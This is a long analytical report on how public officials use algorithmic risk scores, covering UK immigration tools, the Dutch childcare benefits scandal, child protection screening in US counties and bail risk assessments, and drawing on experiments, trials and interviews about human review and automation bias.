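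The Home Office says that it discontinued EMRT in August 2023. Privacy International says that a letter the law firm Wilson Solicitors received in May 2024 contradicts this. The firm supplied evidence for Privacy International's complaint, so it is not neutral, but a regulator can check the letter. Even if the Home Office is right about the date, the tool's effects may have continued, because a harm score from July 2023 could have set a minimum period that kept someone on an ankle tag after the department stopped using the software.

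### Privacy International's complaint

Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office about both tools on 18 August 2025. Most of its claims concern how the Home Office handles data. It alleges that the department gave people too little information, lacked a clear legal basis, reused data collected for other purposes, and kept some of it too long. It also says that the Home Office never carried out a separate data protection impact assessment for EMRT and relied on the one for IPIC, although the tools do different things.

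Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* is more cautious about human judgment. It says that human review is inadequate and that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions. Whether it is depends on the legal test of meaningful human involvement, and the answer could differ between the tools. The harm score looks like the stronger case for Privacy International, because software apparently generated it and it had a direct consequence. With IPIC, an official has to accept the recommendation and somebody then has to enter the action in another system, although both steps could involve little thought.

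Privacy International wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make the processing lawful. After an earlier complaint by the group, the regulator found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive it was to track people continuously with GPS tags. That finding was about the tracking, so it doesn't show whether officials used their own judgment when they reviewed the tags.

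Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating the new complaint but did not quote the regulator. In August 2026, a year after filing the complaint, Privacy International was still reporting no outcome.

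## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and experiments with civil servants

Unlike Home Office caseworkers, who can see what the software proposes, Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims between 2013 and 2019 usually saw neither a proposal nor a score. They got a file and had to decide whether the parent was entitled to the money. Their checks became part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over a minor error. The government resigned in January 2021.

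### How the model chose files

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the excess. Each month the tax authority's benefits office prepared the payments automatically. From April 2013 to November 2019, it first ran new applications and changes through a risk classification model, which estimated how likely each was to be incorrect. It did the same for housing benefit.

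The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, based on a few dozen indicators such as the distance between home and nursery, according to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2020). Staff chose which indicators to offer the model, according to a letter published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The software then calculated weights and cut-offs from examples of correct and incorrect applications. In a letter to parliament, the finance ministry reported that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

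The highest-scoring applications went to officials for manual review. An employee told the data protection authority that these were the top 100 each month, while the office said they were in principle all applications scoring above 0.8, plus the next highest. The figure of 100 can't have applied throughout, because the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or more than 300 a month.

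Many of the training examples came from officials' decisions, including decisions on files that the model had selected. The finance ministry admits that the office wrongly cut some benefits because it had failed to record documents properly. If those cases entered the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have learned to select similar parents. The office also added some randomly selected applications, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because officials judged those applications by the same standards.

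### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers did not know why the model had selected a file. The finance ministry said they did not know the score either, and checked each application against the legal requirements. According to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer, selected cases reached them with only a citizen service number attached.

This resembles the British advances model, where DWP deliberately hides the risk rating, but the Dutch arrangement hid the scores less completely. The ministry later told parliament, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), that a screening team had also received the scores and could pass them to fraud teams and to officials doing manual reviews. Giving reviewers only a service number also did not keep them from learning who the applicant was. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that they looked at applicants'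 nationality, which can affect entitlement, in the benefits system.

Still, most reviewers had no recommended result to defer to, though they could infer that somebody or something considered the file risky, and may have read it with more suspicion. They reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected applications, according to the government study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). In the rest, the benefit stayed the same or went up, so selection did not determine the outcome.

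### Harm from the model, the rules and the officials

The model mainly affected who was checked. When the finance ministry analysed the results, it found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a disproportionate share of those selected. Until October 2018, not being a Dutch citizen raised a childcare applicant's score. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that this was discriminatory and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

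The model did not score dual nationality, although some accounts of the scandal suggest that it picked out people with two nationalities. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. But another indicator measured how long ago a person had received a citizen service number, as a sign of how long they had been in the country, and this may have raised the scores of naturalised citizens.

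Being selected could hurt a family even if the reviewer found nothing wrong. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

The largest debts came from how the office applied the rules. Suppose a mother receives €9,000 in benefit and has to pay €1,000 of the nursery's bill herself, but pays only €900. Until the end of 2019, an official could reclaim the whole €9,000 because of the missing €100. The law did not require this, according to Chris van Dam, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. Van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, said that the administrative courts had helped to keep the harsh practice going for years and, until October 2019, had reasoned away the general principles of good administration that should have protected people.

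It made little difference to a reviewer in 2016 whether the law itself was strict or was only interpreted strictly, because her employer and the courts both supported the strict interpretation. She had lost much of her discretion before she opened the file, and an algorithm was not the cause.

A simple threshold displaced judgment even more thoroughly. According to Amnesty International, if the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, it also assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. Officials should have had to weigh the evidence of intent in each case, as they should have in Michigan, but the office relied instead on the amount owed, which anyone could look up. It applied the label in about 12% of the childcare applications that the model selected.

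Officials also had choices of their own. For childcare benefit, the 2024 government study compared 600 files that the model had selected with 600 that the office had selected in other ways. In one group of 100 model-selected files, officials had stopped the benefit. In 88 of these, the parent had not fully answered a request for information, and officials had sent a reminder in only 6 of the 88. By law, they could stop the benefit only after sending a reminder and waiting for the deadline to pass. Managers share the blame, since some work processes combined the reminder and the stop in a single letter.

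Reviewers could also flag a person so that every later application or change went to manual review. The office's instructions gave them some discretion over when to do this. They flagged 91 of the 100 people in that group, compared with 51 of 100 people whom the office had selected for receiving large amounts and whose benefit reviewers had then stopped. The study gives this difference little weight because the flag rarely led to new requests for evidence. The difference is still the best sign that reviewers treated files from the model differently.

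On most other measures the two groups fared about equally. The state has since recognised 146 of the 500 parents in the model-selected sample as victims of the scandal, and 145 of the 500 in the comparison sample. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from how the office treated anyone it checked. Amnesty International likewise cautions that it does not attribute all the harm to the model.

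The comparison has weaknesses, though. Both groups were people the office considered high-risk, so it can't show how an ordinary applicant would have fared. The two selection methods also shared some data preparation. The office's own staff coded the files, supervised by two outside professors. They recorded what reviewers did but didn't judge whether the decisions were right, so both groups could have been treated similarly but badly.

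### Missing reasons for the reviewer, the parent and the court

The explainability gap is the share of decisions for which an agency cannot give the case-specific reasons that produced the result. The Dutch case shows that this share depends on who asks for the reasons.

Amnesty International calls the model a black box partly because reviewers could not see why it had selected an application. They could still judge the application from the documents, but it was harder for them to judge the model. If they had repeatedly seen "not a Dutch citizen" listed as a reason for selection, one of them might have objected years earlier. The finance ministry now accepts that data specialists need feedback from the people who do the checks.

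Parents needed to know which condition they had failed to meet, but according to Amnesty International, those who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The government study found that 441 of 448 request letters in the model-selected childcare files stated clearly what information the office needed. These findings may both be right, since the office could list the documents it required and still refuse to tell a parent why the ones she sent were not good enough. Amnesty International's evidence also includes an Ombudsman's investigation of 232 families, whose experience may have been worse than average.

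The same study found a written account of the review in 561 of the 600 files. An auditor who counted those accounts as reasons would report an explainability gap of 6.5%, but interviews with parents would probably reveal a much larger one. The written accounts may also prove little, as the template reasons in British immigration reviews show. A safer test would be whether the parent could have answered the letter she received.

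To review a decision, a court needs the legal ground and the evidence for it. A judge could establish that the mother had paid €900 instead of €1,000 and uphold the demand for €9,000, knowing every reason for it. Better explanations would not have helped her while the courts accepted the rule. But a parent who wanted to argue that the selection was discriminatory needed to know about the model. Parents could not get meaningful information about it, which made the selection hard for them to challenge and therefore hard for judges to examine.

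Few of these cases reached a judge. The nearly 93,000 selected applications, including those for housing benefit, led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. In the childcare sample, parents objected or asked for a revision in 67 of 600 cases and succeeded in 46. As with Michigan's appeals, the people who objected may not have been typical, but their success suggests that it was worthwhile to review decisions a second time.

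### Three experiments with a fictional school board

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested how readily Dutch people follow algorithmic advice that conflicts with other evidence. Participants played school board members who had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate.

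The researchers made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so a participant who dismissed her had followed the score. In two of the experiments, the researchers also gave this teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani, to test whether people followed a low score more readily when it matched a negative stereotype.

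| | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the human experts' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio, algorithm against experts (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Dutch name* | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
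| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name* | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

*Participants of Dutch descent only: 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

None of the experiments found automation bias. The abstract describes the civil servants' results as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", but those prior findings were that there was none. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that participants followed algorithms and experts equally often. Among citizens the ratio was close to 1, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest effect in either direction. Civil servants' odds of following the score were roughly half as high when it came from an algorithm as when it came from an expert.

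Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm's advice more often than a human expert's when other evidence contradicts both equally. This sensibly isolates what is specific to algorithms, but it would not count an official who trusts both too much as biased. The experiments also had no group that saw only the written evaluations. Some participants might have dismissed the low-scoring teacher anyway, so the 4.8% does not measure how often participants deferred to the advice.

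The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. In March 2020, citizens were more likely to follow a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan name (odds ratio 1.50), but this result was only just statistically significant, and only on a preplanned one-sided test (p = 0.042). The share who followed the advice rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan name when it came from human experts, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% when it came from an algorithm.

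The difference between those two increases could be due to chance, and the researchers reasonably conclude that algorithms did not make the bias worse. They also conclude that people follow algorithms selectively, but a rise of one percentage point is weak evidence for that. Contrary to the theory's prediction, civil servants followed the low score less often when the teacher had a Moroccan name (odds ratio 0.57).

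### Whether the scandal made officials more alert

The civil servants took part within weeks of the government's resignation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made these participants warier of algorithms and of discrimination. Of all participants, 63% said they knew that public organisations used algorithms, and about a third mentioned the scandal when asked for an example. Among the 498 who had not known that public organisations used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

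This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. With only 498 people, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference, and the difference they found points the same way as in the full sample. Officials who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having used a bad algorithm. Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so comparing 2020 with 2021 also means comparing citizens with officials. The officials may have been more careful all along, or more anxious to appear so, since they answered through a panel with links to the government. The researchers acknowledge that social desirability could explain the result for the teacher with the Moroccan name, and that they can't tell how long any effect of the scandal would last.

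Their use of the scandal to illustrate selective adherence is less convincing. They describe officials as unlikely to override algorithmic recommendations that matched a stereotype. Yet most reviewers saw neither a score nor reasons, and they did not reduce the benefit in 30% to 40% of cases. Reviewers may well have been prejudiced, since they could see an applicant's nationality. That would be ordinary discrimination on top of a discriminatory selection, and it could have happened without reviewers following any advice.

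### What interviews and explanations add

Deference was rare both in Snow's interviews with public officials and in the experiments, but the findings differ on what officials do instead. Snow found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgment, whereas between 77% and 89% of the experiments' participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, as if they had ignored the score. The experiments' design may explain the difference, because a participant who gave the score some weight, but not enough to change her choice, gives the same response as one who never read it. Interviews can detect this partial influence, but only if officials notice it.

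The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it doesn't independently confirm how officials behave under pressure. In Poland, where overriding the tool took extra effort, a third of surveyed staff said they usually or always left a profile unchanged when it seemed wrong.

Telling the Dutch reviewers why the model had selected each file would have been an obvious remedy for their ignorance, but experiments on explanations give some reason for caution. Explanations seem to have made both the clinicians choosing antidepressants and the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* more likely to follow the advice they were given, which helps or hurts depending on whether the advice is good. Neither experiment involved officials deciding benefit claims, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed the form of the advice along with the explanations.

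A reviewer who read "selected because the nursery is 40 kilometres away" might check the distance, find it correct, and take this as confirmation that something was wrong. Without the explanation, she might have asked whether the child attended the nursery, which is what mattered, but she could not have noticed that a selection rule was absurd or discriminatory. If the office had shown her the reasons only after she had recorded a decision, she could have judged the file without their influence and still reported a bad indicator.

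### What a hypothetical case leaves out

Participants in the school board experiments had all the evidence in one small table, with the written evaluation beside the score. In the benefits office, the evidence against a suspicion was often a document that a parent had not sent or that the office had lost. People may weigh contrary evidence well when it is in front of them and still fail to look for it when it is missing. Most participants overrode the score, but this is therefore reassuring only about officials who have a complete file.

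Dismissing one teacher also took no more effort than dismissing another. No participant faced a queue of cases, a manager who wanted fraud savings, or case law that favoured the harsher result. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusations were sound. A survey can't easily reproduce that pressure. The civil servants came from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies, but they were deciding about school staff, so they could not rely on the routines of their own jobs either.

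Participants also made the decision only once. An official who sees a score turn out right 200 times may stop reading the evaluation beside it, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow with experience of a reliable system. They recommend experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly. Such experiments would also need long runs of cases in which the score and the evaluation agree. In their own study, the score and the evaluation always conflicted, so participants had good reason to think about which to believe.

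## Child protection screening in the United States

Child protection staff in some American counties see scores about real children every working day as they decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect an investigator should follow up. Participants in the school board experiments saw a score only once, and it was about fictional teachers. If staff dismiss the wrong report, a child may stay in danger, and if they pursue the wrong one, a family goes through a needless and intrusive investigation.

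### How a call becomes an investigation

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, phones the child abuse hotline because a seven-year-old boy has come to school hungry all week. The call screener asks what the teacher has seen and who lives with the boy. She can also search county records for earlier reports, criminal cases, welfare claims and mental health treatment involving his family. She then recommends an investigation, no further action, or a visit to find out whether an investigation is needed. The call and write-up take 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse, so the screener has no discretion over them.

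In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which adds a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the risk that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the risk that someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report, without the reasons for it. If the boy scores 9 for removal and 15 for another report, and his sister scores 12 for both, the screener sees 15.

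The call screener gets the score only after entering the details of the call, so she has probably formed a view by then. This is close to blind review, except that she doesn't have to record a decision before seeing the score.

If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve closing the report. The county called this a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors approved many exceptions. A screener who disagrees with the default therefore has to persuade a supervisor, much as Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile.

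A screener can accept that a family is high-risk and still close a high-scoring report because she sees no use in another visit. The score estimates risk over the next months or years, while she also has to consider what the caller said and whether an investigator visited last month.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

For its first two and a half years, the tool often showed wrong scores. Its database queries sometimes returned zero where the correct value was higher, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. Most of the wrong scores were too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's database. The county fixed the fault in February 2019.

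In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether screeners followed wrong scores. The fault amounted to an accidental seeded-error test, without the safeguards of a planned one. They compared the score screeners saw with the score the tool should have shown, which the county worked out afterwards. Their data covered January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, and August 2016 to December 2017, after it. They excluded reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports and 27,575 records, one per child per report.

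A score can mislead screeners only if they use it, so De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether they did. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for, but which reports it investigated changed. Among reports whose correct score called for investigation by default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month the tool arrived. The researchers knew of no other change in policy or calls that could explain the jump.

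They then looked at what happened when the score was wrong.

| Reports after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score triggered the default | 66% |
| Displayed score triggered the default, but the correct score would not have | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

The last two rates differ, which they would not if screeners had simply followed the displayed score. Screeners chose to investigate families whose scores were too low about twice as often as the others. The investigations mostly supported those choices. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, and in 15% of the others.

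Screeners were worse at correcting for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. After accounting for the allegations, the children's ages and other details, Cheng and Chouldechova found that a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 12 percentage points compared with a correct score, while one that was too high lowered it by less than 4. Screeners may find it easier to notice a danger the tool has missed than to confirm that there is none, or they may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger.

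The default also seems to have influenced staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer version of the study, found a "slight tendency of automation bias" where closing a report needed a supervisor's approval. The 57% in the table fits this, since staff still investigated most of the reports that the tool had wrongly put under the default. But those reports were not all harmless, since a child with a removal score of 17 may well need a visit even though that score doesn't trigger the default.

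### What the fault reveals that an override rate would not

Staff overrode the default in 34% of reports. That rate alone doesn't show how careful they were, but a fault in the tool allows a comparison. Staff overrode 43% of the defaults that the tool applied by mistake, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of those it applied correctly. Their overrides were better than random, though perhaps not by much. Treating the mistaken defaults as wrong advice gives a sensitivity of at least 0.24.

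Accounting for the fault also corrects a misleading result about race. At the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to send an investigator when a report concerned a Black child than when it concerned a white child. However, the tool was more likely to overstate the scores of white children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for the wrong scores, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An auditor with only the log might have missed this and concluded that screeners were treating the same risk differently. The system could still be biased, because the county's records may reflect unequal treatment.

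De-Arteaga and colleagues show that screeners used both the score and other information, which is enough to establish that the tool had not fully displaced their judgment. They also say that workers corrected for the tool's mistakes in some cases, but this may be too generous. A screener who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the families whose history the tool had missed, because she would see that history in the records, and so she would appear to correct errors she hadn't noticed.

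Among reports whose correct score called for the default, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Taken at face value, this means the displayed score made no difference to these reports, which is hard to reconcile with the other results, including the rise in the investigation rate from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. One possible explanation is that the errors were not random. The fault erased past contacts, so the families with the largest errors may have had the most alarming histories, and staff might have investigated even more of them if they had seen the correct score.

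### Newer screeners follow the score more closely

Screeners could make up for the wrong scores partly because they had done the job without any score and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore asked whether people hired after the agency adopted the tool would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classified screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, and as junior if they had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. There were 11 senior and 16 junior screeners. Another 49 people, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the reports.

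For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in a senior screener's chance of recommending an investigation and 1.1 percentage points in a junior screener's. Over the whole scale, from 1 to 20, the rise was about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Junior screeners recommended investigations less often overall, with a gap of about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 at a score of 20.

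This looks like the beginning of a loss of skill, but the evidence is weak. Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and the score may be less useful in those cases. Newer screeners who follow a useful score closely may also make better decisions than experienced screeners who trust their instincts. The study couldn't show who was right because it had no reliable measure of which children were being harmed.

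Junior screeners did as well as senior ones when the tool was wrong. Among reports without the default, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points for senior screeners and 15 for junior ones. This is the study's most reassuring result, but the junior screeners had been in the job for less than two years and worked alongside people who remembered how to screen reports without the tool.

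If junior screeners replaced every senior one and behaved as they do now, the average effect of an extra point on the score would rise only from about 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points. The larger risk, which this calculation leaves out, is that an office where nobody has ever screened a call without a score has no one to teach newcomers how to do it and no independent standard for noticing when the scores go wrong. Child protection agencies have high staff turnover, so this can happen within a few years. Regular blind reviews would keep staff practiced at screening without a score.

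### Recordings of caseworkers at work

Allegheny's data record screeners' decisions but not what they thought when they saw the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *Sociological Science*) analyses recordings of the workers' discussions.

In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers screen reports in teams. They go through the family's history, read the new report, discuss it and reach an initial view before looking up a score from 1 to 20, which predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. Soon after introducing the tool, the county videotaped 52 of these meetings. Eleven recordings failed, leaving 41 meetings and 207 reports. Teams discussed some of these reports without a score because the county was running a randomised trial. Research assistants transcribed the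 meetings word for word and timed each stage. The researchers sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice, independently, and settled any differences.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, mainly as confirmation. If a team had decided against an investigation and then saw a low score, someone would say it made sense and the team would move on. No one in the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's decision.

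Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". This was reasonable, because any score below 9 means a removal risk of under 5%, and even the top score means only 35%. But a team could get a middling score when it most wanted help. One team, torn over a complex report, looked up the score and got an 8.

When a score conflicted with their judgment, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the decision. They said it gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns. Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. They pointed out that it lacked relevant information, including whether the person reporting was credible, who had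 custody, and whether a social worker was already helping the family.

Some of these objections were sound, because the tool used no information from the new report. Others were guesses, as when caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the tool did not use criminal records. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

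The score changed the result only twice. In the first case, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker admitted to being "on the fence" about the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the second, a team had closed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling the open report.

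These teams clearly kept their influence over the decisions, but that doesn't mean they used the score well. They had already formed a view and had reason to defend it, and caseworkers who scrutinise only the scores they dislike will miss wrong scores that support their view. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more thorough than usual.

### Transcripts compared with logs

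A log would have been a poor record of the same meetings. In both cases where the score changed the result, the log would show a high score and a decision to act on the report, just as it would if the team had agreed with the tool all along. The report that a team closed despite a score of 19 would count as an override, but the log would not show whether the team had a good reason. If the county treated every score above 10 as a recommendation to investigate, the log would also contain many agreements and overrides involving middling scores that nobody had considered.

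Decision times are also misleading. Teams spent 12 minutes on an average report, but less than 3 minutes on the initial deliberation. They spent most of the rest reading, with about 3 minutes on the family's history and 4.5 on the new report. Reading is part of weighing a case, but a team that read for 11 minutes and then decided without discussion would have nearly the same decision time.

Transcripts record only what people say aloud, so they miss a caseworker who silently defers to the score or a screener in Allegheny County who decides alone. The reasons people give after seeing a score may be excuses for a decision they had already made. Transcripts are also expensive and sensitive. Douglas County let the researchers store the data only temporarily and required them to destroy it, whereas a log can cover every report for years. Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions also don't show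 what happened to the children.

### A randomised trial of the score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tracked what happened to the children. Their trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. When a team looked up a family, the software randomly showed or withheld the score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. As in Douglas County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home, but here teams could see it after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. Teams could choose whether to look at the score, and they wrote it down at least 73% of the time when it was available.

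Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the child protection agency doesn't control. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 for every 100 children instead of 17. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the same group, which is narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them. Repeat reports and removals did not fall significantly, although the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals. The evidence that the tool protected children is therefore promising, but weaker than the 21% figure alone implies.

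Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards when teams had the score.

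Grimon and Mills think the score helped by directing workers' attention to other information. It summed up a family's history, which may have saved workers from piecing it together and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' discussion notes somewhat support this. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in difficult reports, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

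So workers probably did gain by attending to other information, but we can only guess exactly how. The changes in wording are small, and each note records only what one person chose to type. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing a score, whatever its value, might have reminded teams to think about family history.

In the trial, seeing the scores appears to have changed which children teams chose, even though decisions were just as unrelated to the scores as in Douglas County. This also weakens Eiermann and colleagues' argument that the lack of association in Douglas County was further evidence that scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider. An agency that checked only how closely its staff followed the tool would have missed the effect. Measuring average discussion length would not have revealed it either, because that did not change significantly.

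### Whether following the score more closely would help

The law did not allow a trial in which the software made the decisions alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They supposed that the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured the software. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score still did at least as well as the software alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The software alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

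They also considered a milder change, a default like Allegheny's for high scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With a default, teams might have investigated some of them. When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1, which left much less excess harm for a default to prevent. The comparison rests on few children (p = 0.070), but it suggests that showing staff a high score can achieve much of a default's purpose without making them ask permission to disagree.

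Decisions followed the score more directly in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation there with 4,752 referrals, in which supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. The county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because children were living away from the homes that had prompted the reports.

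Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate low-risk reports. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and the difference between mornings and afternoons faded over time. Teams may have lost interest in the score. Or they may have learned from it which reports to leave alone and applied that in the afternoons too, in which case the measured effect disappeared because the tool was influencing more decisions.

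## Bail decisions in the United States

Many American judges see a risk score and a recommended action before they decide whether an arrested person should wait for trial in jail. Their decisions provide the best causal evidence on what officials do with such advice, although courts are not strictly public agencies and judges have more independence than caseworkers. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random and record whether the people they release return to court. In two states, researchers have also randomly chosen which cases came with a score.

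### How a criminal record becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring tool that Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). It uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and the other for the risk of a new crime. It also produces a flag that marks a raised risk of violent crime. The scores and the flag all concern what the defendant would do if released without bail.

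In a second step, each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the scores into a recommendation. The formula combines the scores with local law, resources and tolerance of risk, so people with the same record might be recommended for cash bail in one county and supervised release in the next. The people who write the formula have already judged how much risk is acceptable, as with the threshold in the British advances model.

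The judge can follow the recommendation or order something else. The options usually include release on a promise to return, release with conditions such as drug treatment, and cash bail. Some defendants given cash bail stay in jail because they can't pay it.

### Hiding the score at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a hearing shortly after an arrest and chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides could see the defendant's risk assessment, while in the other half nobody could. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020),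 the first analysis of the data, describes the trial as the first known randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts below come from the version they circulated in 2024.

| The tool recommended | Commissioner disagreed, score hidden | Commissioner disagreed, score shown |
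|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Either | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

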